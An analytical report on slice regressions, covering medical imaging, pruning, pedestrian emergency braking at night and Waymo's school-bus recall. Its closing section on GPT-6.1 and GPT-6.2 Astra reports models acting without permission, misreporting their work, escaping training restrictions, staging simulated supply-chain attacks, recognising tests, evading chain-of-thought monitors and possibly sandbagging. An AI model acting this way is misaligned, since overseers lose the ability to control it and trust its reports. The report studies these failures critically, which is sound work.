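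The researchers scored the model by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with a collapsed lung than to a random patient without one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors had already treated the patients with drains, who accounted for 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the model's performance on them.

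In a second test, a model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The difference was statistically significant, but there were only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four. A third gap was larger but probably harmless. A model that looked for abnormalities in limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which the researchers say is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

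Each of these results comes from one version of one model, so they are slice gaps and not regressions.

The same is true of the work on language models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models from five families. For each model they grouped questions on which its predictions were similar and calculated how evenly it performed across the groups. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy there is aᵢ, each group gets a mass

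pᵢ proportional to wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − average)/b)²)

where b sets how quickly a group loses mass as its accuracy moves away from the average. The final score, which they call Harmony, is the entropy of these masses divided by its maximum. It is 1 when the masses are equal and falls when a few groups hold most of the mass. Scores varied widely between benchmarks, and those with lower scores also tended to vary more from model to model.

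The score can be low even when no gap exists. If accuracy is identical in every group, the masses equal the shares, and unequal shares alone lower the score. With the 80%, 17% and 3% split from the worked example in the previous section, a model with no gap would score about 0.53. The main method also draws the groups separately for each model, so it cannot show whether a candidate got worse on the same questions. For that, a developer would need a fixed grouping, which gave similar results when the researchers tried it as a check.

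Fairness tests that compare a pedestrian detector's miss rates by age, skin tone or lighting also measure only how those rates differ within one version, unless the testers run the previous version on the same images.

### Compressed models

Experiments on compression come closer to a real update, because they compare a model with a smaller version that might replace it. Developers compress models to run them faster or on cheaper hardware, which matters in a car. In pruning, they set some of the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. In quantization, they store the weights with less precision.

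Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet models at each of several levels of pruning. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 image classes had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87% and changed accuracy disproportionately on 170 classes. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.60% and changed accuracy disproportionately on 637 classes. Some of these classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger than the gains and affected fewer classes.

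The researchers counted a class if its result was significant at the 5% level, which about 50 of 1,000 classes would reach by chance. The 68 classes at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of uneven harm, while 170 and 637 are far more than chance would produce. Quantization did less damage, with its most aggressive form lowering accuracy by 0.2 points and affecting 119 classes. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-10, an easier task with ten classes, where only one class changed significantly at 50% pruning.

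Part of the apparent harm comes from bad labels. Hooker and colleagues identified the images on which pruned and unpruned models usually gave different answers and asked 85 people to examine a sample. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others. More than half of the images showed several objects, so more than one answer was reasonable and a changed answer was not necessarily worse.

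Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, studied diseases instead of everyday objects. They used four methods to prune two kinds of network, on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions. The classes were very unequal in size, with 44,625 X-ray training images showing no finding and 88 showing the rarest condition. Rare diseases generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it, under all four methods. Earlier medical work had covered only one method, so this result makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one way of pruning.

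The choice of method still made a large difference. SNIP preserved performance on rare diseases best, and even improved the scores of several classes at low to moderate pruning. But some of its advantage may come from training, because the researchers trained the networks after pruning them with SNIP and did not retrain the ones they pruned by removing the smallest weights.

In both studies the overall score generally fell along with the scores on the weak slices, so neither shows a better average hiding a loss. They apply to a team that accepts a slightly worse average in return for speed. A drop of 0.8 points may look acceptable, but some classes can lose much more than that. Khalid and colleagues gave each disease equal weight in their average, so losses on rare diseases lowered the overall score more than they would have in an average over patients.

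### Cases lost in an update

Yan and colleagues measured the negative flip rate, the share of all test images that an old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. The rate was above zero for every pair of image classifiers they compared, even when the new model was much better. Replacing AlexNet, an early design, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a rate of 3%. In many of the updates, the rate was of the same order as the gain in accuracy.

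They also trained one design twice on the same ImageNet data. The error rate barely changed, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of the images flipped from right to wrong. That is 30% of what would be expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the proportion was 32%. The two versions therefore share most of their hard cases, as the previous section assumed, but far from all.

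Yan and colleagues counted flips over the whole test set and did not report whether they were concentrated in particular slices. Even if flips are spread evenly, scores on small slices will change. At the flip rates from the ImageNet experiment, about 6.4% in each direction, a slice of 300 images would have around 19 negative and 19 positive flips. The difference between them would have a standard deviation of about six images, or two percentage points. After roughly one retraining in six, the slice's score would be more than two points lower with no change in the average. A team that watches twenty such slices should expect about three of them to drop that far each time, mostly because of chance variation between training runs.

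Developers can reduce negative flips through training. Yan and colleagues added a training loss term that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old one's, with extra weight on the cases the old model got right. This cut the negative flip rate on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35%, but raised the new model's error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. Just giving those cases more weight in ordinary training lowered the flip rate slightly on ImageNet but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist. Averaging the outputs of many models lowered the ImageNet flip rate to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

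Later researchers have applied negative flips to other kinds of loss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds robustness negative flips, which measure the robustness lost in an update. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), language model researchers now use negative flips to measure losses from both version updates and preference alignment, the training that fits a model's answers to people's preferences. That paper is about teaching a model to decline questions it cannot answer. Its method doesn't change the model's answers and only decides when to withhold them, so the loss comes from withholding correct ones. The researchers set the threshold for withholding answers by measuring this loss on images they had set aside.

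### How common slice regressions are

None of these experiments followed a series of real releases and counted the slices that got worse while the average rose. The compression studies compare an old version with a new one class by class, but the average falls in those comparisons. Yan and colleagues include many updates in which the average rises, but they do not break the flips down by slice. Salaudeen and colleagues found large groups of cases on which better models do worse, but they searched for those groups and did not study successive versions.

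Strong evidence shows that updated models get some cases wrong that the previous version got right. It also shows that models that are better overall can do worse on a substantial part of the data, in tasks as different as reading X-rays and judging online comments. It is not known how often this happens to a slice that engineers would define in advance, such as pedestrians on unlit roads. Results from Miller and colleagues suggest that it is uncommon for broad slices when the added training data is of the same kind. It is probably more common when the slice is narrow, the two versions are close in overall accuracy, or the new training data has a different mix.

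A developer with an archive of past releases could measure the rate directly. It would fix a list of slices, run every release on the same labelled cases, and count how often a slice got worse by more than the normal variation between training runs of a single version.

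## Track tests and crash records of pedestrian braking at night

Researchers have studied pedestrian braking on unlit roads using crash records and track tests. They studied finished cars, so their results reflect headlights, brakes and drivers as well as the detectors that the experiments above tested on images.

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians uses cameras, radar or both to detect a person in the car's path. If a collision is imminent and the driver does not react in time, the system applies the brakes.

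### Fewer crashes on average, but not on unlit roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published the first study of these systems on public roads to cover many manufacturers. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) examined 1,483 pedestrian crashes that police in 18 states recorded between 2017 and 2020. She used only models on which the system was optional, so she could compare cars of the same model and year with and without it. This kept other differences between newer and older designs from affecting the comparison.

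Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, and cars without it had 41.6. Part of this difference had other causes, and after adjusting for model, state, year, headlight quality and the driver's age and sex, Cicchino estimated a 27% reduction (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%).

Insurance records do not show how much of a car's driving takes place after dark, so she needed a second method to study lighting. She counted how often other vehicles had run into the back of the same cars, which pedestrian braking should not affect, and used that count to stand in for the amount of driving:

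odds ratio = (pedestrian crashes ÷ rear-end strikes, with the system) / (pedestrian crashes ÷ rear-end strikes, without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system made no difference, and 0.68 means it cut the odds by 32%. Some states did not record all the details this method needs, so it covered only 646 of the crashes. The overall reduction was 25%, close to the first result, but the reduction varied greatly with the conditions.

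| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| Dark with street lighting, dawn or dusk | 0.67 | 0.44 to 1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 1.32 | 0.75 to 2.33 |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | 1.32 | 0.70 to 2.50 |
| Car turning | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.68 |

Unlit roads are an unimproved slice hidden by a good average. The odds ratio there was 1.32, but this does not count as a slice regression. Only 11% of the 646 crashes, about 71, happened on unlit roads at night, and the interval runs from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling. The study also compared cars with the system to cars without it, rather than a new version of the system to an old one.

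The study included so few crashes in the dark that, judging by the width of the interval, a sample of this size would miss a benefit as large as the daylight one about three times in four. But Cicchino also found that the effect on unlit roads differed significantly from the effect in daylight (p = 0.03). That is reasonable evidence that the system helped less on unlit roads, though not that it had no effect there. The effect also differed significantly between turning cars and other cars, but not between fast roads and slower ones, so the evidence for fast roads is weaker.

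When Cicchino left out unlit roads, fast roads and turning cars, the reduction in pedestrian crashes rose to 49% by the first method and 45% by the second. The overall 27% reduction therefore combines conditions in which the system prevented almost half of pedestrian crashes with conditions in which it had no measurable benefit.

The average also gives unlit roads less weight than their share of deaths. In *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), told the US road safety regulator that 14% of pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened on unlit roads in the dark, but 36% of fatal ones did. If the system prevented 32% of pedestrian crashes everywhere else and none on those roads, it would prevent about 28% of all pedestrian crashes (0.86 × 32%) but only about 20% of fatal ones (0.64 × 32%). Cicchino had too few deaths to check this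 directly. For serious and fatal injuries together, her two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, neither statistically significant.

Comparing identical models did not remove every difference between cars with and without the system. Buyers often got the system by choosing a more expensive trim, and they may drive in different places from buyers of cheaper trims. More than 70% of the crash-involved cars with the system also had high-beam assist, which switches the headlights to high beam when no other vehicle is near. High-beam assist cannot explain the benefit in daylight, but Cicchino thinks it could have inflated the benefit on lit roads at night.

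### A daylight rating, then a night test

IIHS had been rating pedestrian braking only in daylight. It introduced the rating in 2019 and soon made a good result a condition of its safety awards, which carmakers use in advertising. The system was then available on three in five of the vehicles IIHS tested, and one in five earned the top grade, "superior". Two years later, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), it was available on nearly nine in ten, and nearly half of the systems tested were rated superior. The rating helped spread a technology that prevents daytime crashes, but carmakers earned no credit in it for making the technology work in the dark.

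To design a night test, IIHS engineers drove eight small SUVs at dummies on a covered track in complete darkness. Vehicles that scored "superior" in daylight generally dropped one grade, to "advanced", with high beams and two grades, to "basic", with low beams. The exception was the Volkswagen Taos, whose results hardly changed because it used only radar, which does not need light. It had been the worst of the eight in daylight, however. A team that looked only for a gap between day and night results would miss such a car, but a minimum required score would catch it.

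Models with good headlights did not always perform well either. The two models that performed worst on low beams both had headlights that IIHS rated good, while a Toyota C-HR with poor headlights performed best.

The official night test followed in August 2022. Testers drive at 12 and 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road, and at 25 and 37 mph toward one walking along the edge of the lane. They keep the surrounding light below 1 lux, about that of a full moon. They run separate trials on high and low beams and average the speed reductions over five runs. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that, of the first 23 vehicles, four were rated superior, seven advanced and eight basic, and four earned no credit. In daylight, 19 of the 23 had been rated superior or advanced. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every night scenario,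 at every speed and on both beams.

Unlike crash records, a track test can isolate the effect of light, because testers can repeat the same encounter at the same speed and change only the lighting. Running two versions of a system through the same test would also reveal a regression in a particular scenario. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, came close to this when it tested the same four models six years apart.

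For *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), AAA tested the 2019 Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. At 25 mph at night, none of the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. By day, they avoided it in 40% of runs at 20 mph, and at 30 mph only one car avoided it, in two of its five runs. Because AAA used different speeds by day and by night, these figures do not measure the effect of darkness alone.

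For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), testers repeated the night scenario at 25 mph with a 2024 Accord and 2025 versions of the other three. The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, a large improvement but one based on only four cars. Carscoops reports that the Camry never hit the dummy, whereas the Accord avoided it in two runs out of five. With five runs per car, 60% is 12 out of 20, which would give a 95% interval of about 39% to 78% if the runs were independent. But runs in one car tend to have the same outcome, so a different choice of four models could easily have given a much higher or lower figure.

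Nobody can say how much of this improvement is due to the IIHS night test, because there is no comparable group of carmakers to whom the rating did not apply. IIHS made a good night grade a requirement for its highest award in 2023, and says that carmakers have responded to ratings that stress performance in the dark. But some carmakers had started earlier. The 2021 C-HR braked well at night before the official test existed, and so did the four vehicles that earned the top grade on the day IIHS published the first results. Better cameras and software would probably have brought some improvement without the test.

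### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The 60% average covers only a dummy in ordinary, non-reflective clothes. AAA also dressed the dummy in a Class 3 high-visibility outfit, the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that American road workers wear. By day, the cars avoided it 95% of the time, according to AAA's fact sheet *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). At night, the clothing helped some cars but made others fail to detect the dummy at all.

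*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) had already reported a similar problem at IIHS. The researchers drove three 2023 SUVs at a crossing dummy at 25 mph, for a total of 167 runs, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Their brightest setting was 20 lux because the federal government recommends that level for crosswalks. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much each car slowed on average before reaching the dummy, with low beams on. A figure of 100% means the car stopped in time.

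| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

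The strips ran along the dummy's limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy wearing them, however bright the crosswalk was. The Mazda's response to the dummy in black clothing improved greatly with more light, so an engineer who tested only that clothing might have concluded that street lighting solved the problem.

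IIHS had given the CR-V the second-highest grade, advanced, in its night test. Yet on an unlit track with its low beams on, the car did not brake even for a dummy in black, and with its high beams on, it slowed by 40%. The test setups differed, but IIHS's grading method may also explain part of the difference. The grade combines results from several speeds and both beam settings, and gives more weight to high beams if the car switches to them automatically, so a car can be rated advanced despite weak results on low beams.

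Kidd and Spivey do not know why the strips had this effect, but they suggest that the systems may have registered separate segments instead of a complete human form. They also warn that testing organisations around the world use dummies built to a common specification, which may encourage carmakers to develop software that recognises the dummy better than it recognises the variety of people on real roads. The dummy in the standard IIHS test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a pass is evidence about pedestrians who look like that dummy.

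Neither clothing study measured how often such failures happen in traffic. At IIHS, 59% of runs ended in a collision, but the tests used only three cars and a deliberately difficult mix of conditions, and the testers stopped a series early once the outcome was clear. They put the strips on black clothing and left open whether real workwear would also confuse the systems. AAA's result with a Class 3 outfit suggests that it does in some cars. These results show slice gaps, but whether they are regressions is unknown because neither study tested earlier versions of the cars with the same clothing.

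### Crash records of newer cars

If braking at night has improved as much as AAA's track tests suggest, crash records should eventually show it. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) uses data on Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022 involving cars of the same model years. Cars with pedestrian braking hit 438 pedestrians and were struck from behind 1,361 times, while cars without it hit 1,690 and were struck 4,206 times. The odds ratio is (438/1,361)/(1,690/4,206), or 0.80, which is a 20% reduction in the odds of hitting a pedestrian relative to being struck from behind. The reduction was also 20% in daylight. In darkness it was 17%, plus or minus 18 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

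The researchers contrast this with Cicchino's result and with their own earlier study, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (2023), and suggest that newer sensors may work better at night. A simpler explanation for the contrast with Cicchino is that the Swedish darkness category does not separate lit roads from unlit ones. Pooling Cicchino's two darkness categories, including dawn and dusk, by their shares of crashes gives a reduction of between about 15% and 20%, depending on the averaging method. The Swedish figure is therefore what one might expect even if the system still did nothing on unlit roads. The Swedish comparison also lacked Cicchino's adjustments for model and driver.

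Amin and colleagues found no difference in how badly pedestrians were hurt. Among pedestrians reported by emergency hospitals, 12.3% of those hit by cars with the system had serious injuries, compared with 11.9% of those hit by cars without it. The researchers think the system may either prevent a crash completely or not brake at all, whereas late braking might be expected to replace some serious injuries with minor ones. Their explanation would fit the Honda's complete lack of response to reflective clothing on the track.

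A larger American study found a smaller benefit. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool data on vehicle equipment and crashes. The study covers model years 2015 to 2023 and crashes in 16 states up to 2023. Pedestrian braking reduced frontal injury crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%. This figure includes cyclists and scooter riders as well as pedestrians, so it is not directly comparable with Cicchino's 27%. The data also recorded only whether a car left the factory with the system, not whether it was switched on.

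Over the same model years, braking for other vehicles clearly improved, with the reduction in front-to-rear crashes rising from 44% to 53%. PARTS had too little data on pedestrian braking to establish any change over time. Even with data on 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles, the estimated 10% reduction in fatal and serious injuries had a wide interval and was not statistically significant.

Crash records include real drivers, roads and pedestrians, which no track test can reproduce, but they accumulate slowly. IIHS made the night test a condition of its highest award in 2023. The PARTS crash data end that year and the Swedish data end a year earlier, so few cars redesigned to pass the test could have been in either study. Neither study can therefore show whether the improvement on AAA's track has made walking on unlit roads safer.

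## Case reports from released and withheld systems

Crash statistics combine cars running many versions of their software, so they rarely show what one update changed. A recall report can, because the manufacturer names the affected versions. Waymo filed one in December 2025 that traces dangerous behaviour around school buses to a single software release. For language models, the closest equivalents are system cards (the test reports that developers publish with new models) and the case of a model that OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026.

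### Waymo and school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, drivers approaching the bus must stop and remain stopped.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software with the new predictions sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this before the August release. Separate tests of the prediction method and the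 feature could have missed the fault, because it arose from their combination.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

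That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, the company's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions and that it knew of 12 related citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

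The school calendar complicates the evidence for a regression. Schools reopen in August, so the cars would have met many more stopped buses after the release than in the weeks before it. Violations per mile could have risen even if the software had not changed, and Waymo did not state whether the rate it analysed was per mile or per bus. The better evidence for a regression is that Waymo's engineers found a specific change that explains the behaviour.

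### The overall safety figure

When Waymo announced the recall, it also cited its overall record. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told The Robot Report that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The same claim appears in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

Twelve times fewer is a reduction of about 92%. That figure could be correct without measuring how safely Waymo's cars behave around school buses, because it counts only crashes that injure someone. It would be the same if the cars had driven past every stopped bus they met without hitting a child. In the earlier worked example, gains on other slices outweighed a loss on unlit roads, but here the calculation left out the loss entirely.

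The figure also compares Waymo with human drivers, not the August release with the version before it. The public evidence therefore shows a regression in one slice of a system with a good overall record, but it does not show that the August release improved the overall record while making this slice worse.

Even an average that counted traffic violations might have hidden the problem. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove roughly 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or about 1.4 million miles for each of the 12 citations. A more useful measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for every related test, and for the measures and criteria Waymo used to assess its cars "individually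 and in aggregate".

Waymo has not published any school-bus test results from before the August release, so outsiders can't tell whether it had no suitable test, had one that the release passed, or saw a poor result and accepted it. The remedy would be a new scenario group in the first case, more realistic or more numerous test cases in the second, and a stricter pass mark in the third. The collision-avoidance tests that Waymo grades by scenario group might not have caught the problem, because they start from conflicts with other road users, and a car can illegally pass a stopped bus without any conflict.

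### Violations after the fix

Most of what outsiders know comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. On 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. According to the letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), one car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law.

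Four days later, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

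Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. They are only weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo began installing it that day and didn't finish until 17 November. Some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

Later violations are harder to explain that way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes a test in early December. The district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Afterwards, according to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, there were "another two or three violations". By mid-January the total had reached 24. That was five more in about five weeks of school, allowing for holidays, compared with the seven or eight expected at the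 earlier rate. Chance could easily account for a difference that small, so the Austin figures for that winter do not show whether the November fix helped.

Waymo claimed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. That is a low standard. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that the district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it had the cameras. Waymo's 24 in roughly half a school year were therefore about 0.7% of the total, so its cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The district wanted an absolute standard of no violations, regardless of how human drivers perform.

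### The wrong answer from a remote worker

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a National Transportation Safety Board report, reconstructs what happened from video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hit.

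The recall addressed a failure in which the software itself wrongly decided to move off. In this incident, the car stopped correctly, then moved off after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March. If the worker's answer caused the failure, a gate that tested only the software in school-bus scenarios would have missed it. The engineers would also need to test the remote workers, with the same images and time pressure as in service.

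Other evidence suggests that the August release was not the only cause. Austin's school police had cited Waymo cars 20 times by 1 December, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in its recall, which leaves at least eight of Austin's unexplained. Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped at all, whereas the recall concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026, a period that began three months before the August release, according to Education Week (2026). If any of the nine happened in the spring, school buses were already a weak slice before the update made it worse.

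### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the fault. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number" of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

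NHTSA's statement is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The period after the fix lasted almost a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become much less frequent. NHTSA did not publish the number of incidents or how many buses the cars met in each period.

Waymo's reply is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. School was in session for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30, so a total of zero is very unlikely to be luck. This assumes that the district kept filming and citing as before, and that Waymo's cars still drove near schools at the same times of day. Some cars may also have failed to stop without being cited, especially in cities without cameras on every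 bus.

NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The violations may have continued through the winter and stopped in the spring. That would mean the November fix was not enough and something Waymo did later worked. Waymo's statement to Reuters does not identify it.

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that may enter closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several drove into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Stopping freeway driving restricts the operational design domain until a remedy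 is ready. Waymo had refused to make such a restriction for school hours in Austin a year earlier. The newspaper does not link either fault to a particular release, so it is unclear whether either is a regression.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI found losses in named areas of safety in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026, and announced on 28 September that it had cancelled the release. The company intended the model to succeed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, and to do longer tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help.

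Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). But in internal tests it sometimes acted without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, so this was a regression.

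The improvement and the loss may have had the same cause. A model that keeps working when a task becomes difficult is also less likely to stop and ask whether it may continue. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions, and Jain spoke of a trade-off. When a gain and a fault share a cause, engineers can't simply remove the fault and keep the whole gain. Waymo's problem was easier in principle, because it could set its cars to stay stopped for a school bus rather than move out of the way.

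Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. That sounds like a pass mark for particular categories, which good results elsewhere could not offset. The press accounts give neither a pass mark nor scores, so it is unclear whether OpenAI applied a pass mark it had set in advance, as a release gate requires, or made a judgment after seeing the results.

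Recent events may also have made OpenAI more cautious, so a candidate with the same test results might have passed at another time. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around restrictions on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models.

GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, had a similar weakness. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. In these attacks, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. The result may reflect greater capability rather than greater willingness to attack, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts.

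### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra as its most capable model for complex professional work, such as building financial models. OpenAI also said Astra had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of multistep tasks.

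The system card describes losses alongside these gains. According to its summary, quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model acts on people's intentions). But they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". They were also easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, which thezvi considers only a partial remedy.

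The reporting problem is in one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. If OpenAI had required GPT-6.2 to be at least as good as GPT-6 Astra in every safety category, it could not have released the model. It must therefore have tolerated some loss, set a fixed minimum that GPT-6.2 still met, or weighed the categories against each other. The summary doesn't include figures for the loss, so readers can't compare it with the loss that stopped GPT-6.1.

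OpenAI also found it harder to measure how the new model behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so it may behave better in tests than in use. A pass in a particular safety category is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

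A lower score in a system card is not always a safety loss. thezvi notes that results fell slightly on some biology tests, which measure abilities that could help someone make a weapon. A lower score on these tests is reassuring if it is genuine, but thezvi worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

A single case can prove that a failure happens and help explain how. Waymo's recall shows that an update can make a working system dangerous in one situation, and that the cars can keep driving for weeks before the company fixes it. Estimating how often this happens requires knowing how many updates a company issued and how many of them made performance worse in at least one slice.

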